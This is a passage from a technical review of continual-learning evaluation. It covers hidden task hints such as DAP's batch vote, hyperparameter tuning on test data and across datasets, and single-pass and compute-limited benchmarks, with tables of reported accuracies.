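Suppose the network has learned to tell 0 from 1 and now trains on 2 and 3. The penalty discourages changes that would damage the old distinction, and the ordinary loss trains the network to make the new one. Neither trains it to tell a 1 from a 2, because the two digits never appear in the same stage of training. Masana and colleagues call the result inter-task confusion.

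The network also develops a bias towards recent classes. While it trains on 2 and 3, it can reduce its loss by raising those two outputs for any image, because it sees no 0s or 1s, for which this would increase the loss. This bias is only part of the problem. When Masana and colleagues prevented fine-tuning from changing the output weights of old classes, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose only from 7.9% to 10.1%.

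A network can have a class-incremental score of 20% and still remember how to tell the old digits apart. To classify an image correctly, it must choose the correct pair of digits and then the correct digit within that pair. When EWC is given the task number, it chooses the correct digit within the pair 98.64% of the time. A network that did this equally well but picked one of the five pairs at random would score 0.2 × 98.64 = 19.7%. Farquhar and Gal's masking experiment suggests that much of the ability to distinguish the digits within each pair does survive.

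Van de Ven and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and other results in their comparison support it. Replay lets the network compare old and new classes during training. A generative classifier instead learns a separate model of each class and compares them at test time, picking the class whose model fits the image best. It reached 93.82% on split MNIST in the class-incremental setting without training on two classes together. A method can therefore learn to distinguish classes it never sees together if it has another way to compare them.

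The hypothesis doesn't explain all the results. EWC and SI still do poorly in the domain-incremental setting, where the network doesn't need to identify the task. They also retain some earlier learning in the class-incremental version of Permuted MNIST, where the network must identify both the digit and the way its pixels were shuffled. In the 2019 comparison, EWC reached 25.04% accuracy on this version, compared with 17.26% for fine-tuning.

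### DAP and the batch that reveals the task

Removing the task number from the code does not remove every hint. *Generating Instance-level Prompts for Rehearsal-free Continual Learning* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAP (Domain-Adaptive Prompt), which generates a prompt for each image and feeds it to a frozen pretrained model. DAP computes the prompt from the image's features, using a scale and a shift that depend on the model's prediction of the task.

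*Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that DAP takes the most common task guess among the images in a test batch and applies that task's scale and shift to the whole batch. In DAP's evaluation, each batch contained images from only one task. This is easy to do by accident, since evaluation code often tests one task at a time to fill in the table of accuracies.

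As with iTAML's groups of 20 test images, the vote gives the right settings even to images that the model would have assigned to the wrong task.

Zhou and colleagues retested DAP with a batch size of one, so each image had only its own vote. The table gives final accuracies, with L2P, an older prompt method, for comparison. CIFAR-100 was split into 20 tasks of five classes each. The other datasets range from bird photographs (CUB) to a mixture of very different kinds of image (VTAB).

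| Dataset | DAP, batch vote | DAP, one image at a time | Change | L2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90.62 | 58.16 | −32.46 | 79.93 |
| CUB | 94.63 | 52.05 | −42.58 | 56.25 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.76 | 37.99 | −36.77 | 59.22 |
| ImageNet-A | 46.32 | 21.84 | −24.48 | 41.71 |
| ObjectNet | 59.51 | 37.55 | −21.96 | 52.19 |
| OmniBenchmark | 80.65 | 52.53 | −28.12 | 64.69 |
| VTAB | 84.64 | 79.87 | −4.77 | 77.10 |

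DAP had the highest final accuracy in the survey on four of the seven datasets with the batch vote, but came last on six without it. VTAB is the exception, probably because its tasks look so different from one another that one image is often enough to identify the task.

Rerunning the original DAP code would not catch this problem, because that code uses majority voting at test time. The research group AImageLab notes this in the documentation for Mammoth, its continual-learning library, which offers the vote as an optional setting. Two teams could therefore run "DAP" on the same data and get very different results.

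*Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) left DAP out of its comparison because of the fairness problem that Zhou and colleagues had identified. Leaving it out avoids an unfair ranking, but testing DAP one image at a time is more informative because it shows how much of the accuracy came from the vote.

### Testing for a batch-level hint

The test needs only one trained model:

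1. Save the weights after the last task.
2. Predict the test set in its original batches and record the answer for every image.
3. Reload the weights, shuffle the test images across all tasks, and predict again with the same batch size.
4. Reload the weights once more and predict the shuffled images one at a time.
5. Compare the recorded answers image by image.

If the method treats each input independently, the answers should match, apart from rare differences due to rounding. Comparing individual answers is stricter than comparing accuracies, since gains on some images can cancel losses on others.

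Shuffling the test images matters even when they are presented one at a time, because some methods keep adapting during the test and could use a long run of similar images to identify the current task. Reloading the weights between rounds prevents these methods from carrying anything over from the previous round.

Steps 3 and 4 can give different accuracies. In a shuffled batch, a voting method still picks one task for the whole batch, and that task is wrong for most of the images. The method may therefore do worse on shuffled batches than on single images. The shuffled result is good evidence of a leak, but the single-image result is a better estimate of the method's accuracy without the leak.

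Even that estimate applies only to DAP as published. Zhou and colleagues changed the batch size at test time, and a version of DAP designed for single images might score higher than 58.16% on CIFAR-100.

An answer can also change without a vote because of batch normalisation, which many networks use to rescale internal values. If someone leaves it in training mode by mistake, it uses the averages of the current test batch, so each answer depends on the other images. The original score is still unreliable, but the fix is usually a single line of code.

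### When the deployment does know the task

In some applications, the task is known at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of learning several musical instruments, where the player always knows which one to play. Farquhar and Gal describe a wind-turbine safety system that must cope with different winds in different seasons, and it could read the season from a calendar. They also describe a Mars rover that drives onto unfamiliar soil. The rover has no task label unless it can recognise the soil itself.

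If the task label is available, the evaluation can fairly use it, but the claim should then be about choices within a known task. EWC's 98.64% is evidence that a network can still tell 0 from 1 after learning the other digits, but not that it can recognise all ten.

The label also allows a simpler way to remove forgetting completely, by training a separate network for each task and never changing it afterwards. Van de Ven and colleagues divided the same total number of weights among ten small networks and got 76.83% on task-incremental CIFAR-100. EWC reached 76.34%, which is 14.9 points above fine-tuning but half a point below the separate networks. SI reached 74.84%, and only two of the eight methods that shared a network across tasks did better than the separate networks. A task-incremental method therefore needs to show that sharing a network brings some benefit, such as higher accuracy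 or fewer weights.

In practice, task labels may also be wrong some of the time. If each task has its own output layer, a wrong task label always produces a wrong digit. If the task label is right for 90% of images, a method with 98.64% accuracy within tasks will reach only about 0.9 × 98.64% = 88.8% overall.

Batches from a single task can be realistic too. For example, a clinic might process a folder of scans that all came from the same machine, and a vote across the folder would be sensible. A paper that relies on such batches should state the batch size and also report accuracy for single inputs. It should let competing methods use the same vote, since their accuracy might rise just as much.

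## Choosing hyperparameters without seeing the whole task sequence

A model that gets no hint about the task at test time can still benefit from knowledge of later tasks, if someone chose its hyperparameters after seeing how the whole sequence turned out. In most papers, the search goes like this:

1. List some candidate configurations. A configuration gives a value to every hyperparameter, such as a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 128 images and a penalty strength of 2.
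2. Train a new model through the whole task sequence with each configuration.
3. Test every finished model on validation images, which the researchers have held back from each task's training data, and keep the configuration with the highest accuracy.
4. Train through the same sequence with that configuration and report the accuracy on the test images.

*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common way to tune is to train on the whole task sequence once per configuration and keep the best result. This is impossible in a real deployment, because the images from task 1 are gone by task 10 and can't be used to try a second configuration. A team that still had all the images could use joint training instead. Training one network per configuration side by side would avoid the second pass, but it would need far more memory than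 continual learning normally allows.

Some papers also skip the validation images and choose the configuration with the highest accuracy on the test images. Cha and Cho write that most studies do this and cite eleven papers, including the ones that introduced BiC, PODNet and FOSTER, and one that Cha coauthored.

### How much luck a search adds

Even if 30 configurations are equally good, their measured accuracies will differ because the measurements depend on the class orders and random seeds. In Cha and Cho's experiments, final accuracy often has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across class orders. The mean of five runs then has a standard deviation of 1.5/√5, or about 0.67 points.

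The highest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. The winning configuration will therefore look about 2.04 × 0.67 ≈ 1.4 points better than it is. The effect grows slowly with the size of the search:

| Configurations tried | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Expected lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
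| 10 | 1.54 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 2.47 | 1.7 |

If researchers try 90 configurations of their own method on the test data, report the best score, and run the baseline once with its published configuration, this inflates their method's reported gain over the baseline by about 1.7 points.

The calculation assumes that the configurations' scores vary independently. If they all run on the same five class orders, an easy order helps all of them, and the advantage from luck is smaller. The advantage is also smaller when one configuration really is much better than the rest, because it will usually win without luck. Testing the chosen configuration on fresh images and new class orders removes the bias from the reported number, although the search may still have picked the wrong configuration.

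A bad learning rate usually changes a score much more than random variation between runs does. *From Offline to Online Memory-Free and Task-Free Continual Learning via Fine-Grained Hypergradients* (2025) tests two prompt methods on CIFAR-100 with three learning rates. L2P scores 47.4, 71.5 and 67.4, and DualPrompt scores 46.1, 72.0 and 65.7. With each method at its best rate, DualPrompt leads by 0.6 points, much less than the spread of about six points between runs. If DualPrompt ran at its best rate and L2P at the lowest rate, DualPrompt would appear to lead by almost 25 points.

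### Tuning on one dataset and evaluating on another

Cha and Cho's protocol separates the search from the evaluation:

1. Choose two datasets, or two halves of one dataset with no classes in common. Build a task sequence from each, with the same number of tasks and the same number of classes per task.
2. List the allowed values of every hyperparameter, and draw 30 random configurations for each method.
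3. Train through the first sequence with each configuration, using five class orders, and average the results.
4. Compute the harmonic mean of final accuracy F and average accuracy A, which is 2FA/(F + A), and keep the configuration with the highest value.
5. Train new models on the second sequence with that configuration, again with five class orders, and report the mean.

The search covers general hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of passes, and method-specific ones. Methods without a pretrained model always use the same fixed configuration for the first task and the sampled configuration from task 2 onward. Because training on the first task strongly affects later scores, this keeps a method from winning just by training better on that task.

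The preprint covered about 5,000 training runs, and the 2025 journal version reports more than 8,000. In the journal version, Cha and Cho call the procedure the Generalizable Two-phase Evaluation Protocol (GTEP). Each method needs 30 × 5 = 150 runs through the sequence for tuning and five for evaluation, which is 31 times as many as running a known configuration on five class orders.

### Old methods gain the most from tuning

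The preprint first ran the methods on 100 ImageNet classes split into ten tasks, using each method's original configuration from PyCIL, a software library of class-incremental methods. It then tuned every method on one set of ImageNet classes and evaluated the best configurations on a different set.

"Replay" in the table is plain experience replay. WA rescales the classifier's weights so that new classes don't dominate old ones, and PODNet uses distillation on the network's intermediate outputs. The other three methods grow the network. DER (Dynamically Expandable Representation) adds a feature extractor for each task, FOSTER adds one and then compresses the network, and MEMO adds only new copies of the later layers.

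| Method | Original configuration, final | Tuned, final | Tuned, unseen classes, final | Tuned, unseen classes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 41.21 | 44.78 | 44.27 | 61.49 |
| iCaRL | 40.50 | 42.58 | 42.44 | 63.39 |
| BiC | 39.61 | 54.22 | 58.77 | 71.81 |
| WA | 53.34 | 54.67 | 59.89 | 72.93 |
| PODNet | 46.66 | 55.35 | 57.48 | 71.76 |
| DER | 61.96 | 63.31 | 70.23 | 77.12 |
| FOSTER | 60.68 | 58.36 | 61.46 | 68.41 |
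| MEMO | 59.59 | 57.91 | 61.94 | 71.35 |

With the original configurations, BiC (2019) is worse than plain replay, and MEMO (2022) beats it by 20.0 points. With tuning, BiC gains 14.6 points and MEMO loses 1.7, so MEMO's lead shrinks to 3.7 points. Luck can explain only about a point of BiC's gain. On the unseen classes, the lead is 3.2 points, so BiC's improvement was not specific to the images used for tuning.

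Comparing a new method with a badly configured old one can make three years of research look more productive than it was. But tuning didn't help BiC enough in every setting. In a six-task version with a larger first task, tuned BiC reached only 37.1%, below replay's 42.9%.

On the unseen classes, FOSTER and MEMO beat the older WA on final accuracy, by 1.6 and 2.1 points respectively, but trail it on average accuracy, by 4.5 and 1.6 points. FOSTER in particular does comparatively badly in the middle of the sequence and catches up by the end.

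BEEF, another recent method that expands the network, produced no usable result with ten ImageNet tasks because training was unstable and the loss became undefined (NaN, or "not a number"). With six tasks, it trained normally and reached 75.1% accuracy on unseen classes, close to DER's 75.8%.

Cha and Cho also plot accuracy alongside training time and number of parameters. Of the methods plotted, DER was the most accurate and took relatively little time to train, but its number of parameters grew in proportion to the number of tasks. BiC, BEEF and MEMO took at least as long to train as DER and were less accurate.

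### EASE and RanPAC: configurations that fail on new data

Cha and Cho's other experiments use methods that start from a pretrained model. EASE trains a small adapter for each task, while RanPAC passes the pretrained model's features through a fixed random projection before classifying them. With configurations tuned on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, EASE reached 61.96% on ImageNet-R split into ten tasks, and RanPAC reached 79.59%. ImageNet-R contains drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, so it looks very different from the bird photographs.

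Another pair of experiments holds the evaluation fixed and changes only the tuning data. Both use the same half of ImageNet-R for evaluation, in ten tasks:

| Tuning data | EASE | RanPAC | RanPAC's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of CUB-200 | 63.36 | 80.40 | 17.04 |
| The other half of ImageNet-R | 78.33 | 80.70 | 2.37 |

EASE loses 15 points when its configuration comes from the bird photographs, while RanPAC loses almost nothing. Most of the gap between them in the first row comes from EASE's configuration, so a reader who saw only that row would probably overestimate how much weaker EASE is.

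The search on CUB-200 may have chosen a configuration that trains EASE's adapters too weakly for the drawings and paintings in ImageNet-R, since bird photographs may need little adaptation. In repeated runs with the CUB-200 configurations, EASE's final accuracy on ImageNet-R was 61.96% with ten tasks and 61.94% with twenty, and the standard deviation between class orders was only 0.06 points. Task division and order would make this little difference if the adapters had barely changed the pretrained features.

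RanPAC's configurations failed in a different way. With hyperparameters tuned on ImageNet-R, RanPAC averaged 38.53% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers often get wrong, with a standard deviation of 31.11 points over five runs. EASE reached 53.99% in the same experiment. Probably none of RanPAC's runs scored near 38%, so its mean is misleading.

If three runs reached 63.9% and two collapsed to 0.5%, the chance level for 200 classes, the mean would be (3 × 63.9 + 2 × 0.5)/5 = 38.5% and the standard deviation would be 31.1 points, almost exactly as reported. RanPAC's average accuracy in this experiment was 67.65%, with a standard deviation of only 3.37, so the collapses probably came at the very end of the sequence.

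RanPAC's final accuracy had a standard deviation above 15 points in five of the 20 comparisons that moved a configuration to new data, and at most 2.6 points in the other 15. For someone choosing a method, an occasional collapse is a very different risk from mediocre accuracy in every run. When the spread is this large, a table should therefore give the individual runs, or at least the median and the number of failures.

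The prompt methods also performed similarly in this comparison. After tuning on half of CUB-200, L2P, DualPrompt and the newer CODA-Prompt reached 66.0%, 65.5% and 66.7% on half of ImageNet-R in 20 tasks. On the other half of CUB-200, DualPrompt reached 59.8% and CODA-Prompt 58.2%, although each varied by nearly two points between class orders. Their published improvements on CUB-200 had been about seven to ten points per method.

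### Have the methods really lost accuracy?

Cha and Cho conclude that most of the best recent methods fail to replicate their reported performance. Their experiments are good evidence that published margins depend on tuning, but can't show that absolute accuracy fell, because the evaluation uses different images from the original papers.

In the ten-task ImageNet experiment, six of the eight methods with results were more accurate on the unseen classes than on the ones used for tuning. DER's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 70.2%. The new classes may be easier to tell apart, so this increase does not show that the protocol made DER better. For the same reason, a lower score on another dataset would not show that the original result was inflated.

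The ranking also changed less than the conclusion suggests. On final accuracy, 24 of the 28 pairs of methods in the ImageNet table have the same order in the first results column and on the unseen classes, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.71. Three of the four swaps involve BiC. Tau is lower on average accuracy, at 0.57, but DER ranks first in every case.

A low score under this protocol can come from a weak method, from a configuration that doesn't suit the new data, or from a search that never found a good configuration. Cha and Cho's experiments on halves of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 help to separate these, because they used both datasets for tuning and both for evaluation. This table gives the mean final accuracy of the same eight methods:

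| Task layout | Evaluation data | Tuned on CIFAR | Tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks | CIFAR | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Ten tasks | ImageNet | 52.5 | 52.7 |
| Six tasks | CIFAR | 59.4 | 52.5 |
| Six tasks | ImageNet | 57.1 | 54.9 |

With ten tasks, the CIFAR configurations did slightly better than the ImageNet configurations on CIFAR and slightly worse on ImageNet, as expected if having similar tuning data mattered most. With six tasks, however, they did better on both datasets, for all eight methods. The ImageNet search therefore seems to have missed good configurations or ranked them too low.

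In the six-task CIFAR evaluation, MEMO beat WA by 64.6% to 61.4% with the CIFAR hyperparameter configurations but lost by 50.6% to 56.1% with the ImageNet ones.

Thirty random draws per method also cover some methods' search spaces less thoroughly than others. In Cha and Cho's lists, Replay has 5,000 possible configurations, while FOSTER has six more hyperparameters than Replay and 50 million possible configurations. The chance of drawing at least one of the best 5% is the same for both, 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. But if a method needs several values to be right at once, a configuration in its best 5% may still perform much worse than its best one.

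The ImageNet results show a hint of this. For FOSTER and MEMO, the winning configuration had a harmonic mean about half a point lower than the original configuration. That could be noise, but the search evidently didn't improve either method. Adding each method's published configuration to the 30 random ones would have been a safeguard requiring little extra compute.

The protocol also needs a control that runs the original configurations on the evaluation data. If BiC had scored 45% there with its original configuration and 59% with the new one, the effect of tuning would be clear without comparing across datasets.

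Poor transfer still matters to someone who has only bird photographs for tuning, because they will get 63% accuracy from EASE on that half of ImageNet-R instead of the 78% it can reach with suitable tuning. They may be better off with a method that works with almost any reasonable configuration, even if its best accuracy is lower.

### Tuning on the first task

Lee and colleagues asked how much accuracy a method loses when the search uses only data that would really be available. They compared end-of-training tuning with four alternatives:

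- First-task tuning tries every configuration on the first task and keeps the winner for the whole sequence.
- Current-task tuning chooses a new configuration for each task, using only that task's validation images.
- A third scheme also chooses for each task, but adds the validation images of earlier tasks, which someone has to store.
- A fourth replaces those stored validation images with a sample from the method's exemplar memory.

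They applied these to five replay methods: plain experience replay (ER), iCaRL, ER-ACE, ESMER and DER++. DER++ extends Dark Experience Replay and is unrelated to the DER in the ImageNet table. The search combined ten learning rates with three values for each of a method's penalty strengths, so DER++ had 90 configurations and ER had ten. Each result is the mean of three runs.

The next table gives the mean change in final accuracy, relative to end-of-training tuning, for the class-incremental results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and CORe50, a dataset of objects filmed in different surroundings. It leaves out iCaRL on CORe50 because the published row repeats iCaRL's CIFAR-100 numbers exactly, apparently by mistake. The last column gives the number of single-task training runs for 90 configurations and ten tasks.

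| Tuning scheme | Mean change, points | Times a model trains on a task |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 0 | 910 |
| First task | −0.7 | 100 |
| Current task | −0.4 | 910 |
| Seen tasks, stored validation images | −0.9 | 900 |
| Seen tasks, sample from memory | −3.0 | 910 |

First-task tuning lowers accuracy by less than a point on average and uses about a ninth of the computation. Lee and colleagues report a difference of 0.62 points, but the differences in their table average 0.79 with the repeated iCaRL row and 0.74 without it. The discrepancy doesn't affect their argument.

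They conclude that no scheme is consistently better than the others. That is fair for most of the schemes, but the one that samples from memory loses three points on average, which is substantial. Lee and colleagues point out a possible reason for this loss. The model has already trained on the images in its memory, so its accuracy on them is a biased measure of what it has retained.

Hyperparameters still matter, despite the similar averages. On CIFAR-100, the 90 configurations of DER++ ranged over about ten points, and only a few came close to the best. In an appendix to the first version of the paper, Lee and colleagues tested a default learning rate of 0.001 with all penalty strengths set to 1. On CIFAR-100, iCaRL reached 11.5% with these defaults and 54.3% with end-of-training tuning. DER++ led it by 34.6 points with the defaults but by only 1.7 after tuning. However, the default learning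 rate was lower than any in the search, so this comparison tests a bad learning rate rather than normally published values.

The averages also include one large loss, on CORe50, where DER++ fell from 51.9% with end-of-training tuning to 46.1% with first-task tuning. ESMER rose from 45.1% to 47.1%, so DER++ went from leading ESMER by 6.8 points to trailing it by one point. First-task tuning can therefore change which method looks best, even though it lowers accuracy only slightly on average.

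DER++ may be vulnerable because its penalties are meant to preserve old knowledge, and the first task gives a poor idea of how strong they should be. For EWC, first-task tuning cannot choose the penalty strength λ. The penalty is a sum over earlier tasks, so it is zero during task 1, and every λ gets the same score apart from random variation. Lee and colleagues' finding for replay methods therefore doesn't carry over to methods that rely on a weight penalty.

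First-task tuning still lost only 0.39 points on average in sequences of 20 unequal tasks, with two to nine classes each. But the first task in these sequences had nine classes, as many as any later one. A sequence that started with only two classes would have been a harder test.

The first version of the paper, from April 2024, recommended tuning on the first task outright. The revised version, which added CORe50, instead recommends choosing any of the realistic schemes based on factors such as the computation required, and calls for benchmarks whose first task is less typical of the rest.

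### Why the two results are compatible

Cha and Cho found that fair tuning can greatly reduce a margin, and Lee and colleagues found that a realistic search does about as well as an unrealistic one. These findings come from different comparisons. BiC's accuracy changed because it was tuned carefully instead of being run in its original configuration. Lee and colleagues tuned every method carefully in every scheme and changed only the data that the search could use.

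Both studies suggest that a proper hyperparameter search for each method matters more than running that search on the whole task sequence. The ten-task CIFAR and ImageNet comparisons are consistent with this, since exchanging the tuning datasets changed mean accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

The main exceptions arise when the tuning data differ from the later data in a way that changes which configuration is best. In an ordinary CIFAR-100 benchmark, the ten tasks are random groups of similar photographs, so the first is a good sample of the rest. CUB-200 is a poor sample of ImageNet-R, at least for tuning EASE. First-task tuning would probably fail in the same way if a sequence began with bird photographs and continued with paintings, but Lee and colleagues' benchmarks don't include such sequences.

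More recent experiments also give mixed results. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) tuned combinations of methods on one task order, then trained the fixed configurations on 100 tasks in a different order. The ranking from the first stage of the search was close to the final ranking. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studied models that keep adapting to unlabelled test images, and reused learning rates from one benchmark on others. The methods AdaContrast and RoTTA improved, but CoTTA did better with its default rate.

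### Earlier proposals

Tuning on only part of the sequence predates both studies. A-GEM, an online continual-learning method that uses stored examples to restrict weight updates, was tuned on the first few tasks and then run on the rest with that configuration fixed. Tuning on several tasks rather than one lets the search measure forgetting. *TiC-LM* (2025) similarly tunes on the first ten months when training language models on more than 100 successive months of web text.

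Matthias De Lange and coauthors proposed choosing a configuration again at each task. Researchers first measure the accuracy the model can reach on the new task when nothing protects the old ones. They then start with strong protection and gradually weaken it until accuracy on the new task is close enough to that level. For example, if the unprotected model reaches 90% and the researchers accept 80%, they keep the strongest protection that still allows 80%.

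This procedure needs no data from later tasks, but someone has to choose the acceptable loss and the size of each step, which are themselves hyperparameters. Lee and colleagues add that it assumes researchers know which direction to move each hyperparameter and how the hyperparameters interact. *Online Hyperparameter Optimization for Class-Incremental Learning* instead learns which configurations work as the sequence proceeds, and estimates their accuracy on small validation sets that it rebuilds at each stage.

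Learning rates can also be chosen using separate benchmarks. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) chooses the learning rate for each benchmark by the rate's average validation score on other benchmarks, which have different images and a different kind of change. For a given type of network, this method chose the same rate for every benchmark.

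### Which procedure to use

The right procedure depends on the claim and on the data that are available:

- To rerun a published result, use the published configuration first.
- To compare methods on a benchmark, tune all of them on separate classes with the same task layout, including the simple baseline. Give each method the same number of runs and include its published configuration among the candidates. Then run both the published and the winning configuration on the evaluation data, which separates the effect of tuning from the effect of new images.
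- To claim that a method will work on unfamiliar data, tune it on at least two datasets that differ from the evaluation data, and report each result. A single dataset can produce an accident like MEMO's.
- To deploy a replay method when only the first task is available, tune the learning rate on that task. For a penalty that protects old knowledge, use the first few tasks. If there is only one and it has enough classes, split it into several smaller tasks so that the search can measure forgetting.
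- If later tasks are likely to look very different, prefer a method whose accuracy changes little across configurations, or one of the schemes that choose again at each task.

With a small computing budget, it is better to try fewer configurations of every method than to tune the new method thoroughly and leave the others at their defaults. Whatever the procedure, researchers should rerun the best configuration with new seeds and class orders before reporting it. If its accuracy falls by a point or so, the higher figure was probably just luck, and they should report the new one.

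## Limiting the passes over the data and the computation

Even when methods are tuned fairly, they can differ in how much training they use. A method that needs 70 passes over every task is unsuitable when each image is available only once. A method that does three times as much computation per image may score higher only because of that extra computation. Limiting passes and limiting computation are separate checks, because a method can make a single pass over the data and still do a lot of computation on each image.

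### What a single pass takes away

iCaRL's 70 passes over a CIFAR-100 task with 5,000 new images add up to 350,000 images, not counting stored ones. In batches of 128, that is 2,800 updates, compared with 500 for a single pass in batches of ten.

Batches of ten are also noisy. If a task has ten classes, each class is missing from a batch with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a typical batch lacks three or four of them, while a batch of 128 almost always contains all ten. Each update on a batch of ten therefore pushes the output layer towards the classes in that batch.

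Limiting training to a single pass does more harm to methods that combine several losses. iCaRL and WA use a classification loss and a distillation loss, which partly conflict, so the network needs many updates to find weights that keep both losses low. If the earlier version of the network also had only one pass, its outputs are poor targets, and distillation preserves its mistakes. A single pass also ends too early for some learning-rate schedules, such as one that first lowers the rate after 49 passes.

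*Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of a single pass without forgetting by merging all the classes into one task and presenting the images in random order. On CIFAR-100, a network trained from scratch averaged less than 10% accuracy. Adding replay, distillation and contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar features to images of the same class, raised this towards 20% but slowed training. A very low single-pass score can therefore result from learning too little, rather than from forgetting.

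### LibContinual's single-pass results

In the single-pass CIFAR-100 experiments that Li and colleagues published in December 2025, WA finished at 9.52% and iCaRL at 16.16%. L2P and RanPAC, which both start from a pretrained model, reached 79.07% and 88.14%. The next table compares some of these results with the library's reruns under the original conditions, using ten tasks and whichever metric the rerun reported. LwF (Learning without Forgetting) is a distillation method that stores no images, and MoE-Adapter4CL adds small trainable modules to a pretrained model of images and text.

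| Method | Metric | Original conditions | Single pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Final | 10.95 | 5.27 | −5.68 |
| LwF | Average | 44.88 | 13.53 | −31.35 |
| iCaRL | Average | 63.67 | 19.74 | −43.93 |
| WA | Final | 51.62 | 9.52 | −42.10 |
| L2P | Final | 82.85 | 79.07 | −3.78 |
| DualPrompt | Final | 83.22 | 76.22 | −7.00 |
| CODA-Prompt | Final | 85.33 | 81.73 | −3.60 |
| RanPAC | Final | 91.83 | 88.14 | −3.69 |
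| MoE-Adapter4CL | Final | 78.91 | 79.42 | +0.51 |

Li and colleagues don't specify the number of tasks or stored images for the single-pass runs, so the two columns may differ in more than the number of passes. These possible differences probably don't explain the large drops. LwF has no exemplar memory, and it still lost 31 points. If the single-pass runs used five tasks, the matching rerun for WA would be the one at 58.58%, and its drop would be even larger.

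The pretrained methods lose so little because the one-pass limit doesn't apply to pretraining. Their networks already produce useful features, so only small additions need training on the stream. RanPAC compares each image's features with a prototype for each class, and one pass is enough to compute the prototypes. The experiment is therefore good evidence for starting from a pretrained model, but weak evidence that RanPAC prevents forgetting better than WA does.

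The limit also changes how the older methods rank. WA led iCaRL by 12 points in Cha and Cho's tuned ImageNet comparison but trailed it by 6.6 points in the single-pass results, probably because iCaRL assigns each image to the class with the nearest average in feature space and so depends less on a well-trained output layer.

### What else changed in the single-pass runs

Three of the largest drops combine two changes, the limit to a single pass and the loss of the task number at test time. GPM fell from 74.43% to 13.40%, TRGP from 78.22% to 13.36%, and API, which adds units to the network when it needs them, from 80.93% to 12.85%. All three had the task number at test time in the reruns, but the single-pass comparison groups them with class-incremental methods, which don't receive it. Removing the task number alone lowered EWC's accuracy by more than 40 points in the CIFAR-100 experiments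 of Masana and colleagues, so it could explain most of these drops. Running GPM for many passes without the task number would separate the two effects.

OCM, a replay method for online learning, is listed among the pretrained methods with 41.20% on CIFAR-100. This is probably a mistake, because the library's rerun of OCM used an ordinary ResNet-18. On ImageNet-R, OCM scored 2.12%, while every other method in the pretrained group scored above 62%. If OCM did train from scratch, it was the best such method on CIFAR-100 by 16 points, and a single pass can work better than WA's result suggests.

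Li and colleagues also don't report a new hyperparameter search for the single pass. A learning rate that suits 70 passes in large batches may work badly for one pass in batches of ten, so retuning might recover some of the lost accuracy.

Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, tuned each method for the stream with 200 search trials on the first four of 20 CIFAR-100 tasks. They stored 2,000 images. Each batch had ten new images, and the network made three updates on it, with different stored images each time.

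Plain experience replay (ER) finished at 28.2%. Six more elaborate versions of replay finished between 28.2% and 30.4%, and training on the same data in shuffled order reached 35.3%. The best version beat ER by 2.2 points. This is about 3.4 standard errors, given the spread over five seeds, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small after several years of new methods.

The number of stored images drawn for each update mattered more than most of the new ideas. SCR, a contrastive method, drew 118, while ER drew ten. With 8,000 stored images, ER rose from 34.9% to 43.0% when it also drew 118, matching SCR. Each ER update then processed 128 images instead of 20, or 6.4 times as many. SCR's apparent advantage came from this extra computation. Counting only passes over the stream would not have revealed this difference.

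### A stream that does not wait

Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, turned computation into lost data. In their protocol, new images keep arriving while a method trains. Suppose method A keeps up with the stream and method B takes twice as long per batch:

1. Both methods label batch 1, receive the correct answers and start training on it.
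2. A finishes before batch 2 arrives. B is still training, so it labels batch 2 with its old weights and never trains on it.
3. B is ready again for batch 3 and skips batch 4.

After 1,000 batches, A has trained on all of them and B on 500. More generally, if images arrive at a rate v_s and a method can train on v_m images per second, it uses this many images in Δ seconds:

min(v_s, v_m) × Δ

Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error, and one term of that bound is inversely proportional to this number. On a fast stream, halving a method's speed doubles that term, though not necessarily the error.

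Ghunaim and colleagues used CLOC, a stream of 39 million dated photographs, where the task is to say which of 712 regions a photograph comes from. At each step, a pretrained ResNet-50 trained on 128 new images and 128 from a memory of 40,000. They measured online accuracy, which is the accuracy on each new batch before the model trains on it, averaged over the stream. The fast stream ran exactly as fast as ER could train:

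| Method | Cost relative to ER | Share of batches used | Online accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 1 | 100% | 20.3 |
| ER-ACE | 1 | 100% | 19.4 |
| LwF | 1.33 | 75% | 18.7 |
| RWalk | 2 | 50% | 16.1 |
| MIR | 2.5 | 40% | 11.9 |
| PoLRS | 3 | 33% | 13.6 |
| GSS | 6 | 17% | 9.1 |

RWalk penalises weight changes, MIR searches the memory for the images whose predictions a new update would worsen most, and PoLRS trains three copies of the network to choose a learning rate. Methods that needed more computation were almost always less accurate. ER was also the most accurate method with memories of 10,000 and 20,000 images.

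The choice of stream speed favours ER, because a slower stream would give the other methods time to finish. Ghunaim and colleagues therefore also tested a stream slow enough that no method had to skip any batches. RWalk beat ER on this stream, but only when ER left its spare time unused. When ER made extra updates to match the computation of each method it was compared with, it beat them all, including RWalk. It led PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17. In a third test, they delayed ER so that it trained on no more new batches than each of the other methods, and ER still performed better.

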